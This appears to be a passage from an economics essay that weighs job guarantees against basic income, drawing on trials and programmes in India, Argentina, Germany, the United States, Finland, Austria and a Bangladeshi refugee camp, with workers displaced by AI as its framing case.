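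Higher wages can lead employers to hire more people when a few employers dominate a local market. For example, if a farmer employs ten workers at 100 rupees a day and must offer 110 to attract an eleventh, all eleven must be paid 110. The wage bill would rise by 210 rupees, from 1,000 to 1,210, so the farmer doesn't hire if the eleventh worker's harvest is worth 150. If a reliable public job pays 110, the farmer must pay the first ten workers 110 anyway, so the eleventh adds only 110 to the bill and is worth hiring. If the public job paid 160, the farmer would not hire the eleventh worker and might let others go.

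Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar think this kind of employer power explains much of what they found. Their experiment supports the claim that public jobs raise private pay even for people who don't take them, and it was far larger than any trial in a rich country. But it compared a well-run guarantee with a badly run one, and the guarantee paid roughly what farm labourers could already earn. Clément Imbert and John Papp compared Indian districts that got the scheme early with those that got it later. They also found that private wages rose, but that public work replaced some private work. The two studies' findings on jobs differ, and the effect probably depends on how much power local employers had to begin with.

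### When a legal right to work is not enough

Indian officials often did not provide the work the law promised. Puja Dutta, Rinku Murgai, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle used a national survey from 2009–10 and found that about 44% of the rural households that wanted work under the scheme got none. The shortage was worst in some of the poorest states, such as Bihar, which had the greatest need for the jobs but the weakest administration. Applicants rarely received the allowance the law offered as compensation.

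Those who did get work were often paid late. The law required payment within 15 days, but Rajendran Narayanan and colleagues examined millions of payments from 2016–17 and found that only about a fifth arrived on time. A labourer who needs to buy food this week can't use a wage that comes in two months, and may take a worse private job that pays daily. Late pay therefore makes the guarantee a weaker alternative to private work, which is why faster payment alone could raise private wages in Andhra Pradesh.

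In *Is Workfare Cost-Effective against Poverty in a Poor Labor-Surplus Economy?* (2016), Murgai, Ravallion and van de Walle compared Bihar's scheme with dividing the same budget equally among everyone. The equal payments reduced poverty more. The scheme was better targeted at poor people, since few rich people want low-paid manual work, but participants gave up other earnings to take part, and some of the budget went on materials and administration.

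That result is the most direct comparison of the two policies, and it favours cash. The comparison would change if the roads and ponds that the workers built were valuable enough. It also reflects the scheme as Bihar ran it, with many applicants turned away. Guaranteed work reliable enough to raise private wages, as in Andhra Pradesh, would have helped many people who never joined. The comparison is also simpler than it would be in a rich country, because few of Bihar's rural poor had unemployment benefits to lose.

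In December 2025 India's parliament replaced the 2005 act with a new law, the Viksit Bharat Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin) Act. It raises the number of guaranteed days of work from 100 to 125 and allows the programme to pause for up to 60 days a year in the sowing and harvest seasons. Most states must now pay 40% of the cost, whereas the central government used to pay all the wages of unskilled workers. The central government also sets an allocation for each state, and a state that spends more must pay the excess itself. A poor state therefore has a strong reason to turn applicants away once its allocation runs out.

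### Argentina's Jefes plan

Argentina came closest to a national programme of the kind MMT economists propose. Unemployment reached 21.5% in May 2002, after the country defaulted on its debt and abandoned the peso's fixed link to the dollar. The government based its *Plan Jefes y Jefas de Hogar Desocupados*, a programme for unemployed heads of household, partly on the American economists' design. Those with children or a disabled household member could receive 150 pesos a month, then worth about $45, for at least 20 hours a week of community work or training. The central government paid the wages, and local authorities and community groups ran most of the projects. Some two million people joined within about a year.

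In the middle of a financial collapse, the government was impressively quick to create work for roughly one in eight members of the labour force, at a cost of about 1% of national output. But the programme was not a guarantee. It excluded people without dependants, closed to new applicants in May 2002, only weeks after it opened, and paid too little to support a family.

Emanuela Galasso and Martin Ravallion evaluated Argentina's Plan Jefes y Jefas in *Social Protection in a Crisis* (2004). They found that it lowered unemployment and protected some families from extreme poverty, but drew as many participants from outside the workforce as from the unemployed. Most participants were women, and many had not been looking for work. They also found that many ineligible people got in, while many eligible people were left out.

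As Argentina's economy recovered, the government moved participants into training schemes or a cash benefit for mothers that required no work, although many of the women had said they would rather have the job. Half of the people who joined the programme came from outside the workforce, so a cost estimate that counted only the officially unemployed would have missed them.

### Finding useful work

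All these programmes had trouble finding work that was useful, suited the applicants and did not take business from anyone else. The Marienthal staff solved this by giving applicants individual attention. Hannah Quinz and Jörg Flecker, sociologists at the University of Vienna who interviewed the participants, concluded that the benefits depended on work that people found meaningful and that suited their health and circumstances. Some older participants were satisfied to stay in the job until retirement, while others wanted training so that they could leave.

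That approach is hard to scale up. If every ten workers needed one supervisor, 8.5 million guaranteed jobs would need 850,000 supervisors. A government would have to recruit them during a recession and decide what to do with them afterwards.

The French enterprises must find work that local firms don't already do, such as sorting waste, repairing household goods or delivering groceries to isolated residents. Much of this work is useful, but it brings in little money because firms usually do the profitable work already. Evaluators of the first territories reported that some enterprises hired people faster than they could find tasks for them. The rule protects private jobs, but it makes the public jobs more expensive and makes it harder to find enough work for the people in them.

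To ensure that the money reached workers, India's law required at least 60% of spending to go on wages, banned contractors and restricted machinery that would replace labour. These rules limited corruption and created more days of work, but they left projects short of materials. An earth road without proper drainage can wash away in the next monsoon. A government that wants lasting results has to spend more on materials, which leaves less for employing people.

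### What remains untested

No programme in a rich country has offered a job to everyone who wanted one. In the Marienthal pilot, about 60 people, or 1.5% of the local labour force, held guaranteed jobs, and nobody could move into one straight from a private job. The pilot therefore provides very little evidence of how many people would leave private jobs for the $25-an-hour jobs Ayanna Pressley has proposed.

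The MMT claim that a fixed wage steadies inflation across a whole economy is untested for the same reason. A town has no meaningful inflation rate of its own, and its wages follow national agreements. Argentina provides only weak evidence. Consumer prices there rose by about 41% in 2002, when the peso collapsed, and by less than 4% in 2003, when the Jefes plan was near its largest. The programme evidently did not stop prices from settling, but they would probably have settled without it, because the peso had stopped falling and around a sixth of the workforce was still unemployed. It is less clear how a guarantee would affect inflation in an economy already close to full employment.

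None of these programmes has had to cope with large numbers of people losing their jobs to AI. The Marienthal participants had spent years out of work, and many had health problems. An accountant who lost a $60,000 job last month has recent skills and a mortgage, and might find a minimum-wage job renovating furniture much less attractive. The Austrian result for people around 50 is more encouraging for such a worker, because it shows that two years in a subsidised job can lead to a new career. But firms in other Austrian industries were still hiring at the time, and a subsidised job would be less likely to lead to ordinary work if AI had reduced hiring in those industries too.

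## What unconditional cash payments have achieved

Trials of cash payments are more common than trials of guaranteed jobs, and their results on work are mostly consistent. People who receive unconditional payments typically work one or two hours a week less, and few give up paid work. The results are mixed on whether the money improves people's lives for long.

### A basic income for single Germans

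In August 2020 Mein Grundeinkommen, a German charity that supports basic income, invited people to apply for €1,200 a month for three years, and more than two million applied. The charity ran the trial with the German Institute for Economic Research (DIW Berlin). *Basic Income Pilot Project*, the institute's project page, says that about 140,000 private donors paid for the trial.

Applicants had to be 21 to 40 years old, live alone and take home between €1,100 and €2,600 a month. They could not be on long-term unemployment benefits, because the state would have cut those benefits in response to the payment. The charity invited 20,000 of them to a first survey, half supporters of a basic income and half opponents. The researchers then sorted 8,971 eligible people into groups of 32 who were alike in income, schooling, health, politics and other respects. They kept 53 groups and drew two people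 from each at random to receive the money, plus one extra person. This gave 107 recipients and a comparison group of 1,580. (The charity paid 122 people in all, but 15 had agreed to talk to journalists, so the researchers left them out.)

The payments were tax-free and raised recipients' incomes by between 46% and 110%. Bernhard and colleagues followed 99 recipients through official employment records. The share with a job was 0.3 percentage points lower than it would have been without the money, give or take about five points. Full-time work fell by 5 points and part-time work rose by 3. Recipients worked 1.3 fewer hours a week than the comparison group, or about 3% of a full week. Both groups were young and worked longer hours than before the trial, but recipients added 1.4 hours a week while the comparison group added 2.8.

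Shorter hours reduced public revenue. Each month the government received €42 less in income tax and €49 less in social insurance contributions per recipient, and paid €3 more in unemployment benefits. The total loss was €94, or nearly 8% of the €1,200 payment, so a government funding the payment itself would have spent almost €1,300. This estimate is very imprecise because there were so few recipients. The true figure could be anything from a small gain to a loss of about €225, or 19% of the payment.

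WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026), a statement from the university where one of the trial's leaders works, says that the public and academic experts had expected a much larger fall in work. The trial is good evidence against the idea that most people would stop working if they had €1,200 a month. It is weaker evidence about the cost of a universal payment, because even a small change in hours adds up to a lot of money across a whole population.

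### Lasting gains in well-being

Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, found large improvements in recipients' mental health (0.31 standard deviations), life satisfaction (0.43) and sense of running their own lives (0.32). An improvement of 0.31 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people to about 62nd place from the bottom.

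Most of the gains lasted after the payments stopped. A combined index of mental health and well-being was 0.38 standard deviations higher during the payments and 0.36 higher a year and a half after they ended. Satisfaction with income, however, was 0.68 higher after six months, 0.35 higher at the end of the three years, and almost back to normal afterwards.

Recipients saved about €455 a month more than the comparison group, gave about €90 a month more to charity, relatives and friends, and spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends. Bohmann and colleagues think changes like these kept people happier after the money stopped. They suggest that a few years of payments could do lasting good at a much lower cost than permanent payments.

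Savings are a simpler explanation for at least part of the effect. Someone who saved an extra €455 a month for three years would have ended up with about €16,000 and still had it 18 months later. If savings explain the gains, the gains could fade as people spend the money.

The well-being results also rely on self-reports. The researchers had planned to measure a stress hormone in participants' hair, but too few people gave samples. Recipients may have felt they owed positive answers to a charity that campaigns for basic income. But only half of them had supported the policy at the start, and by the end they were no more likely to support it than the comparison group. Their answers about work also matched official records. Recipients may have exaggerated somewhat, but that probably does not explain effects this large.

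### A thousand dollars a month in Texas and Illinois

OpenResearch, a non-profit organisation that Sam Altman helped to fund, ran a larger trial in the United States from November 2020 to October 2023. Two local charities paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years and another 2,000 people $50 a month. Participants were 21 to 40 years old, came from the areas around Dallas and Chicago, and had household incomes up to three times the poverty line. Average household income was about $29,900, so the larger payment added about 40%. The final main survey had a 96% response rate.

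*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* reports that, not counting the payments, recipients earned about $1,800 a year less than the comparison group. They also worked about 1.4 fewer hours a week, and the share with a job fell by 3.9 percentage points. The researchers call this a fall in labour market participation, but it measures whether people had jobs, and recipients were more likely to look for one. Partners cut their hours by about as much as recipients did. By the researchers' preferred estimate, household earnings fell by about $3,300 a year, or 29 cents for each extra dollar paid.

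Older accounts of the trial give smaller numbers. The July 2024 version of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* put the fall in participation at 2.0 percentage points and in income at $1,500. The current figures, from September 2025, combine surveys with employers' reports to the states, and the reports show a larger fall in work than the surveys do.

Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. The researchers found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs and could rule out a rise in hourly pay of more than 60 cents, although many supporters of cash hope it will let people hold out for better jobs. The average spell without work lengthened by 0.8 months, from 7.8 months. People in their twenties may have studied more, though the evidence is weak. Recipients were more interested in starting businesses but did not clearly start more of them.

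Recipients reported higher well-being in the first year, but the gain shrank in the second and had disappeared by the end of the trial. A separate analysis of the trial, which Bohmann and colleagues cite, ruled out an improvement in mental health of more than 0.028 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the German gain.

The policy still gave recipients something they valued, since some chose to work less when they could have kept all their hours and had more to spend. How much that matters depends on whether one judges the payment by its effect on output or by the choices it gives people.

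### Why the two trials differ

| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People receiving the main payment | 107 | 1,000 |
| Monthly payment | €1,200 | $1,000 |
| Average household size at the start | 1 | 3 |
| In work at the start | 94% | 58% |
| Change in share with a job (margin of error) | −0.3 points (−5 to +5) | −3.9 points (−7 to −1) |
| Change in weekly hours (margin of error) | −1.3 (−3.3 to +0.6) | −1.4 (−2.6 to −0.2) |

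The two trials found similar effects on hours worked. Their employment results differ by 3.6 points, but that gap could easily be chance, because the German trial was too small to rule out a fall as large as the American one. Newspapers overstate the difference when they report the German trial as proof that people keep working and the American trial as proof that they stop.

There may also be a real difference between the two countries in how people cut back. Employees in German firms with more than 15 staff can generally demand shorter hours unless the employer has a business reason to refuse. In the American trial, 44% of those in work at the start wanted more or fewer hours. Someone who wants to work four days a week and can't may quit instead and look for another job later.

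Chance cannot explain the gap in mental health. Bohmann and colleagues think the main reason is that the Germans lived alone and controlled the whole payment, while the American payment of $1,000 went to households averaging three people, or $333 each if shared equally. The Germans also had public health insurance and stronger protection at work, so they could spend more of the money on things they enjoyed.

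Savings probably also mattered. The German recipients saved more than a third of their payments, whereas the researchers' best estimate is that American recipients ended the trial with about $1,000 more net debt than the comparison group. It is easier to feel secure after payments stop if you have saved some of the money. All of these explanations come from comparing two countries that differ in many ways, and no trial has varied household size or health insurance to test them.

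### More than a hundred American pilots

Many American cities have run their own trials, often with federal pandemic money. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts 122 that started between 2017 and 2025 and paid about $481 million to more than 40,000 people. In the 30 that were randomised and published results on employment, the payments raised the share of people with jobs by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

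That average is misleading because it counts a trial of 100 people as much as one of 3,000. Half of the 30 trials paid 151 people or fewer. With about 150 people in each group, chance can easily produce a 10-point gap in either direction, and individual results ranged from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20. The trials also lost touch with an average of 37% of their participants. A Los Angeles trial that paid 3,202 people $1,000 a month for a year lost 55%. If people who found work were more willing to answer the last survey, the results would look better than they should.

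In the four trials that paid at least 500 people, employment fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points. Corinth and Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calculate that employment fell by about 1.8% for each 10% increase in income, in line with earlier research. They advise against relying heavily on any of these trials to predict the effects of a permanent national payment. Even the best ones took place during or soon after the pandemic.

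### Unemployed Finns and all Alaskans

In a trial that began in January 2017, Finland's national benefits agency, Kela, paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month for two years. They could not refuse to take part. The payment was about the same as the basic unemployment benefit it replaced, but recipients did not have to look for work and kept the money if they found a job.

Taking a full-time job therefore let a recipient keep about 23 cents more of each euro earned than under the ordinary rules. The economists Jouko Verho, Kari Hämäläinen and Ohto Kanninen still found no clear change in employment in the first year, a result that Bernhard and colleagues cite as similar to their own. In the second year, recipients worked about six more days than the comparison group, but this difference is hard to interpret because the government had just tightened the rules for ordinary benefits.

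*Universal Basic Income* (2019), an essay based on early results, reports less stress and anxiety among the Finnish recipients. In Kela's final evaluation, they rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the comparison group. Less than a third of either group answered that survey, so the gap may partly reflect who replied. The trial does show that dropping the conditions attached to benefits did not make unemployed people less likely to work. A much better reward for working did not get many of them into jobs either, which suggests that obstacles such as health, skills and a lack of suitable vacancies mattered more.

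Unlike all these trials, the Alaskan dividend goes to nearly everyone and has no end date. In 2019 it was $1,606 per person, or about $134 a month, so a family of four received $6,424. Jones and Marinescu compared Alaska with a synthetic control made up of other states and found that the dividend had no effect on the share of people with jobs, while the share working part time rose by 1.8 percentage points.

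Jones and Marinescu suggest that some Alaskans worked less but that others found jobs because residents spent their dividends locally. A trial with a few hundred recipients cannot detect that kind of effect. But the dividend is too small to live on, and it comes from a fund built on oil revenue, so Alaskans pay no income tax to finance it.

### The negative income tax experiments

The American government ran four randomised experiments between 1968 and 1980 to learn whether a guaranteed income would make people stop working. They took place in New Jersey and Pennsylvania; rural Iowa and North Carolina; Gary, Indiana; and Seattle and Denver. About 8,700 people took part, according to Corinth and Mayhew. The payments worked as a negative income tax, usually falling by 30 to 70 cents for each dollar a family earned.

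In a 1985 review, the economist Philip Robins found that husbands cut their work by the equivalent of about two full-time weeks a year, wives and single mothers by about three, and young people by about four. That is roughly an hour and a half a week for husbands, close to later results in Germany and the United States, and a little over two hours a week for wives and single mothers.

These experiments had serious flaws. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* lists mistakes in assigning families to groups, uneven dropout and inaccurate reports of income. Families that reported less income received larger payments, so some of the apparent fall in work was probably unreported work. The real reductions may therefore have been smaller than Robins's averages.

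Early analyses also found that the payments led more couples to separate. This helped turn Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan against a guaranteed income, which he had championed under Nixon. Later researchers disputed the finding, and the OpenResearch trial found no significant change in marriage or divorce.

### Temporary, small and paid for by others

A person who knows that payments will stop in three years has good reason to keep a job. In standard economic theory, a 30-year-old who receives $1,000 a month for three years should spread the money over a lifetime and spend only about 10% of it before the payments end. If so, a permanent payment would affect work far more than a trial shows.

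The American recipients spent nearly all the money as it arrived, so a permanent payment might not change their working hours much more than the trial did. The German recipients saved over a third, and might have worked less if they had not needed to prepare for the payments to end. But the effects in the American trial grew over time and then seemed to shrink as the last payment approached, which suggests that the deadline influenced recipients there too.

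The best test of how the length of payments matters is in Kenya, where GiveDirectly promised about $22.50 a month to every adult in some villages for 12 years and in others for two years. In a third set of villages, it paid about $500 at once. After two years, the economist Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found no fall in the total amount of work under any of the three plans. Many people moved from working for others to running small businesses, and more did so with the lump sum or the 12-year promise than with two years of payments. These results suggest that a long-term promise of payments need not discourage work where people lack the money to start a business, but they are much weaker evidence about office workers in rich countries.

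Small trials also miss the influence people have on one another. A firm may refuse a four-day week if one employee in a hundred wants it, but may reorganise the work if thirty do. In the Canadian town of Dauphin, Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner estimated that labour market participation fell by about 11 percentage points during the guaranteed income scheme, and attributed nearly 30% of the fall to living in a community where everyone could claim. The full drop is almost three times the American effect, but part of it may have occurred because Dauphin's payment shrank by 50 cents for each dollar earned, which reduced the reward for work.

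The trials also leave out taxes. The charities' payments did not reduce what recipients kept from an extra hour's work, but a tax like Widerquist's would reduce it sharply for low earners. The German and OpenResearch trials measure the effect of having more money, while a national scheme would also lower the reward for working. The negative income tax experiments come closest, among the randomised trials, to combining the two effects. They found larger reductions in work among wives and single mothers than among husbands, and a national scheme might repeat that pattern.

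### What would change if jobs were scarce

Most recipients in these trials either had a job or could expect to find one. The German trial excluded the long-term unemployed, and American employers were hiring quickly for most of the OpenResearch trial. Large-scale job losses from AI would probably strengthen some of the findings and weaken others.

The loss of work would matter less if there were too few jobs. Suppose 100 people want jobs and there are only 90. If a basic income led four workers to quit, employers could replace them with four of the ten people waiting for jobs, and 90 people would still be working. The government would still collect tax on 90 wages, so most of the revenue loss that the German researchers measured would disappear. If there were 100 jobs, nobody would be waiting to fill the four vacancies, and output would fall.

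People might also be slower to leave a job. The OpenResearch trial found larger falls in work and income in Texas than in Illinois, and jobs were growing faster in Texas, so workers there may have felt more confident of finding another. This is weak evidence, because Texas also had lower living costs, a lower minimum wage and less generous benefits, and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance.

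The gains in well-being would probably be smaller for unemployed people than for the German recipients, who kept their wages. Because those wages already covered the rent, the Germans spent their extra money on travel and evenings out, and saved a good deal. An unemployed person would spend most of €1,200 on rent and food. The payment would still help, and Finland's results suggest that people feel better when they receive the same money without conditions.

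The payment would also do less for people's position at work, because being able to leave a job is worth much more when another employer is hiring. Susann Fiedler, a leader of the German trial, told WU Vienna that simply having that option changes how people experience the job.

No trial in a rich country has paid a basic income to people who have just lost good jobs. The American payment added about 40% to the income of households that mostly kept working, but it would replace only a fifth of the accountant's lost $60,000 salary. The accountant would almost certainly keep looking for work, and the trials offer little evidence on how long the search would take or how the money would affect the accountant's health in the meantime.

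## Whether a job gives people something money does not

An accountant who loses a job loses colleagues and a daily routine as well as a salary. Supporters of a job guarantee think a public job would restore some of the company and routine, while a monthly payment would not. Supporters of a basic income answer that people can find company and purpose without an employer, and that many jobs provide little of either.

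### What Jahoda found in Marienthal

The argument for jobs draws heavily on Marie Jahoda's research in Marienthal. In 1931 and 1932, after the textile factory there closed, Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that about three-quarters of the settlement's families had nobody in work. Although people had far more free time and the library had stopped charging for loans, borrowing fell by about half between 1929 and 1931. When the researchers watched people walk down the main street, most of the men stopped at least twice, while most of the women, who still had households to run, stopped once or not at all. One woman who longed to return to the factory said it was "not only for the money".

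Jahoda later built a theory on these observations. A job's obvious function is to provide an income, but she argued that it also has five "latent functions" (Bähr et al., 2022). It gives people a share in a purpose larger than their own, status and identity, regular contact with people outside the family, required activity, and a structure for the day, the week and the year. Employers don't set out to provide these things, and workers mostly take the job for the pay. Someone without a job could join a choir and set an alarm clock, but Jahoda doubted that many people would keep this up without the need to earn a living.

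The Marienthal study could not separate the effects of losing work from the effects of losing money. The researchers grouped families by how well they were coping. Those they called unbroken had about 34 schillings a month per adult, counting each child as part of an adult, and those they called apathetic had about 19. Poverty may therefore explain much of the despair, and a fair test has to compare a job with cash equal to its wage.

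### Tcherneva and Standing

Pavlina Tcherneva and Guy Standing, a British economist who helped found the Basic Income Earth Network, debated the right to work in a 2012 issue of *Basic Income Studies*. Standing (2012), in *Why a Basic Income Is Necessary for a Right to Work*, argued that nobody has a real right to work without first having a right to an income. He thought that creating as many jobs as possible does not advance the right to work, because most jobs put people under someone else's orders. Tcherneva (2012), in *The Job Guarantee*, replied that Standing had misdescribed the modern proposals and that a guarantee would help change the nature of work.

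Tcherneva, whose account of what work gives people resembles Jahoda's, says in *What Do Poor Women Want?* (2012) that work lets people learn, feel useful and gain standing in their families and neighbourhoods. She also draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who thinks people are free only when they have a real chance to live in a way they value. She takes this to mean that a government that wants to make people freer must find out what they want, make it available and remove whatever stops them from taking it up. A cheque gives only part of that freedom to a mother who wants a job but cannot find one, or cannot find childcare.

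Supporters of basic income also use Sen's ideas, because money gives people many choices besides employment. Tcherneva suggests a compromise, the "participation income" proposed by the economist Anthony Atkinson, which would pay people who contribute to their community. She would like this more than Standing would, because someone would have to decide what counts as a contribution.

Standing argued at greater length against guaranteed jobs in openDemocracy's *Why a Job Guarantee is a bad joke for the precariat* (2018), where "precariat" is his name for people who live on insecure work. He thinks the jobs supporters usually mention, such as clearing up the environment and social care, look like the tasks British courts give to offenders, and that supporters would not want them for their own children. He also expects the offer to become compulsory, with neighbours and politicians calling anyone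 who refuses a job lazy, officials cutting that person's benefits, and the government testing who is fit to work.

Ayanna Pressley's resolution guards against this by keeping existing benefits, but Standing's fear is reasonable because later legislatures can change the rules. Even in the recent Marienthal pilot, people who refused the training could lose their benefits.

Standing's objection about unpaid work is harder to answer. Suppose two neighbours each look after a frail parent at home. Under a guarantee that pays for care, each could earn $52,000 a year by looking after the other's parent, but nothing by looking after their own. Paying people for family care would fix this, but officials would have to check what happens inside private homes, and much of the money would go to care that people already give. A basic income would support both neighbours however they spent the day. FitzRoy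 (2018) proposes combining a modest basic income with local authority jobs that pay less than the minimum wage. That would help carers, but the low pay would make people more likely to look down on the jobs.

Standing also rejects the common argument that unemployed people are less happy than workers. He says the fair comparison is between people in bad jobs and people with no job but enough to live on, and he expects the two groups to be equally happy. He cites a 2017 Gallup survey in which only 15% of the world's workers felt engaged by their jobs, and a British survey in which 37% thought their job made no significant contribution.

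Some research supports Standing's view of bad jobs. In a study published in 2011 that followed several thousand Australians, Peter Butterworth and colleagues found that unemployed people who moved into the worst jobs ended up in poorer mental health than those who stayed unemployed. *Is any job better than no job?*, by Beck, Warren and Lyonette, applies Jahoda's theory to underemployment, which includes having too few hours or a job below one's skills. If people can have a job and still lack what Jahoda thought jobs provide, the kind of work a guarantee offers matters a great deal.

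### Work, cash or neither in a refugee camp

The most direct test of a job against equal cash took place in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh, where about 750,000 people had fled from Myanmar in 2017. Bangladesh does not allow the refugees to take formal jobs. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) recruited 745 adults aged 18 to 45 who had not worked in the previous two weeks. A screening questionnaire classed 78% of them as depressed.

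Hussam and colleagues randomly assigned 149 blocks of the camps, each with five participants, to one of three groups for eight weeks. In 33 blocks, people received 50 taka a week (about $0.60) for answering a short weekly survey. In another 33, they received 450 taka a week for the same survey, enough to at least double what they normally consumed. In the other 83, the researchers offered work at 150 taka a day for an average of three days a week, so workers also received about 450 taka a week. Four times each working day, the workers walked around their block and marked on picture sheets what 15 neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours a day.

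The researchers combined seven measures, including depression, stress, life satisfaction and self-worth, into one index. Compared with the group that got almost nothing, the index was 0.21 units higher among workers and 0.06 higher among people who received only cash. The difference between work and cash was too large to attribute to chance, while the effect of cash alone was not clearly different from zero. Life satisfaction, however, rose in both groups. The severity of depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations among workers, compared with 0.15 after a year of weekly counselling in the same camps. Workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on memory and arithmetic tests. Some of their gains remained six weeks after the work ended.

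At the end, Hussam and colleagues offered the workers one more week and asked what pay they would accept. About 70% would do it for nothing. About 55% of all the workers preferred the unpaid week to receiving 200 taka (about $2.50) for answering a brief survey. The abstract of the published version gives the share who gave up cash to work for free as 66% instead of 55%. By either figure, more than half of these very poor people gave up money to work another week.

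The results support Jahoda's general claim better than they support her list of five functions. Workers had only slightly more conversations than people who received only cash, and the extra ones took place on days off. Giving some workers a calendar of all their working days in advance did not improve their well-being, but this was a weak test of time structure because every worker already had some kind of schedule. The clearest change was in status at home. When participants ranked themselves against the most valuable member of their family, who counted as a ten, workers ranked themselves higher than people who received only cash. Workers also felt worse the longer it had been since they last worked, so simply having the title of employee does not seem to explain the gains.

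Most of the difference between the effects of work and cash came from men. Their depression fell sharply with work and rose slightly with cash alone, and their sense of their worth to the family followed the same pattern. In a community that expects men to earn the family's living, a payment without work may remind them that they are not doing so. Women's depression fell modestly with either work or cash, and both made women more confident of their right to make household decisions. But the women in the experiment were those whose husbands had let them take part, so they may not represent other women.

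Hussam and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept and warn against applying the numbers elsewhere. The work was light, part-time and useful, the employer was kind, and the job lasted only two months. The refugees also had very little else to do and almost no legal way to find a job, whereas an American with a basic income could study, volunteer or look for paid work. The experiment is strong evidence that a job can do more for idle people than the same amount of money, but much weaker evidence about a 40-hour week for someone with other options. Recipients in the German cash trial had larger gains in mental health than the refugees got from cash, but nearly all of them already had jobs.

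### The women of Argentina's Jefes plan

Less rigorous evidence comes from a national programme, Argentina's Jefes plan. Tcherneva and Randall Wray visited some of its projects in 2005. *Public Employment and Women* reports that women made up more than 70% of those who turned up for work, and that every woman they interviewed wanted to work rather than receive a welfare cheque for the same amount. In a government survey of what participants liked about the programme, income was among the least common answers, behind others such as learning and helping the community.

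The women's projects included food kitchens, day nurseries and centres for victims of family violence. Many of the women had previously worked only as domestic servants, often in conditions they found humiliating. Some designed and ran their own projects in the programme, which gave them more control than most jobs at this wage do. Mitchell's *Work not UBI* cites a Dutch report that treats such autonomy as protection against growing pressure at work. Through the day nurseries, the guarantee also paid for some of the care that Standing wants governments to recognise.

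These interviews have obvious weaknesses. Tcherneva and Wray favour a job guarantee, and their survey was informal. They also spoke only to people who had chosen to join the programme, so they missed any woman who would have preferred cash and stayed at home.

The women's choices are more informative. Plan Familias, the cash benefit to which the government later moved many of them, paid more than the job. By 2007 a mother of two received 185 pesos a month from it, compared with 150 pesos for working. In a pilot in the district of Ituzaingó, 94% of the eligible people switched, but in Santa Fé fewer than half did. The government promoted the cash benefit heavily and, according to Tcherneva, used some pressure. Some women may also have stayed in the job because they distrusted the new scheme. Still, many people in Santa Fé kept a job that paid less than staying at home. Elsewhere, some women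 who had switched kept working on their old projects without pay.

Many women also took the extra money when they could get it. A person can prefer a job to the same amount of cash but prefer somewhat more cash to the job, and the choice probably depends on how much more cash is offered and how many children are at home.

### Jobs created to confer self-respect

The social theorist Jon Elster raised a more basic difficulty in a 1988 essay on the right to work. He thought that self-respect is a by-product, something people gain while aiming at something else. Workers respect themselves partly because they produce things that others want, and a customer's willingness to pay is good evidence that they do. Suppose a government hires a man to rake leaves because he needs self-respect. He knows why he was hired and that nobody would otherwise have paid for the work, so the job gives him little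 reason to think better of himself.

People may want work done even if no customer pays for it. Firefighters do not sell their services, and few of them doubt that their work is useful. Elster's argument applies to a guaranteed job only if the task would not be worth doing for its own sake. But some programmes run short of useful tasks, as the French enterprises did, and the public notices, as when Americans in the 1930s joked that the initials of the Works Progress Administration stood for "We Poke Along".

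In the refugee experiment, a task that researchers had invented raised people's sense of their own worth. This seems to contradict Elster, but the researchers had told the workers that aid organisations would use the data to improve services, so the workers had reason to think somebody wanted the results. They did not believe the job existed to raise their self-respect.

Participants in Argentina knew that the government had created their jobs because they were unemployed. According to Tcherneva, those with little education or formal work experience valued the work enormously and felt useful, even when they were kneading bread or sorting rubbish. Those with more education and better previous jobs were glad to help but did not regard the jobs as "real work", and wanted to return to private employment. The recent Marienthal pilot improved the well-being of its participants, most of whom had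 been out of work for years.

This evidence suggests that Elster was wrong about many long-term unemployed people, for whom a modest public job is a step up. He may well be right about laid-off professionals, who compare the guaranteed job with the one that AI took over. The accountant might feel more useful doing the books for local charities than sorting donated furniture. But a programme would have to find work that matched those skills, and the AI that replaced the accountant could do most of the bookkeeping.

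### What unemployed Austrians want

Lehner, one of the Marienthal pilot's evaluators, also asked unemployed people which policy they wanted. For *What Do Unemployed Workers Want* (Lehner, 2026), interviewers telephoned 1,215 jobless Austrians between May and July 2021. They described both policies to each person, with both paying the same randomly chosen amount of €1,000, €1,500 or €2,000 a month after tax. The lowest amount was close to the average unemployment benefit, the middle one was a low wage, and about a third of full-time workers earned less than the highest.

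| Monthly payment | €1,000 | €1,500 | €2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support a job guarantee | 73% | 88% | 91% |
| Support a basic income | 53% | 63% | 71% |
| Support both | 47% | 60% | 70% |
| Would accept a guaranteed job | 34% | 69% | 84% |

Most respondents did not see the policies as rivals. Between 20% and 28% supported only the job guarantee, and no more than 6% supported only the basic income.

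The wording favoured the job guarantee. Interviewers described it as voluntary and said nothing about losing other benefits, whereas they said the basic income would replace all existing social benefits. Neither description mentioned taxes. A basic income of €1,000 on those terms would leave many unemployed people no better off, yet 53% supported it. The job guarantee covered only people who had been unemployed for more than a year, so most respondents were not yet eligible. Lehner acknowledges that the survey compares whole packages and cannot show which feature accounts for the gap.

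The question about accepting a job is the most relevant to Jahoda's theory. Respondents' benefits averaged about €910 a month, so a job at €1,000 would have paid them only about €90 more on average. About a third said they would take it and 59% said they would not. A good number of unemployed people therefore seem to value work enough to do it for almost no extra money. Most do not, or consider the wage unfair, since it was well below the minimum in any Austrian industry. At €1,500, twice as many would accept. Most refugees in Bangladesh would work a few hours a day for nothing, but the Austrians had benefits to live on and could hope for other jobs.

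People in poorer health and those with lower benefits were more willing to accept a guaranteed job. People from more prestigious occupations and those who had been unemployed longer were less willing. These are correlations, and people reluctant to take a job may stay unemployed longer as a result. Still, the prestige result fits what the better-educated participants in Argentina said, and suggests that office workers displaced by AI would be relatively hard to attract.

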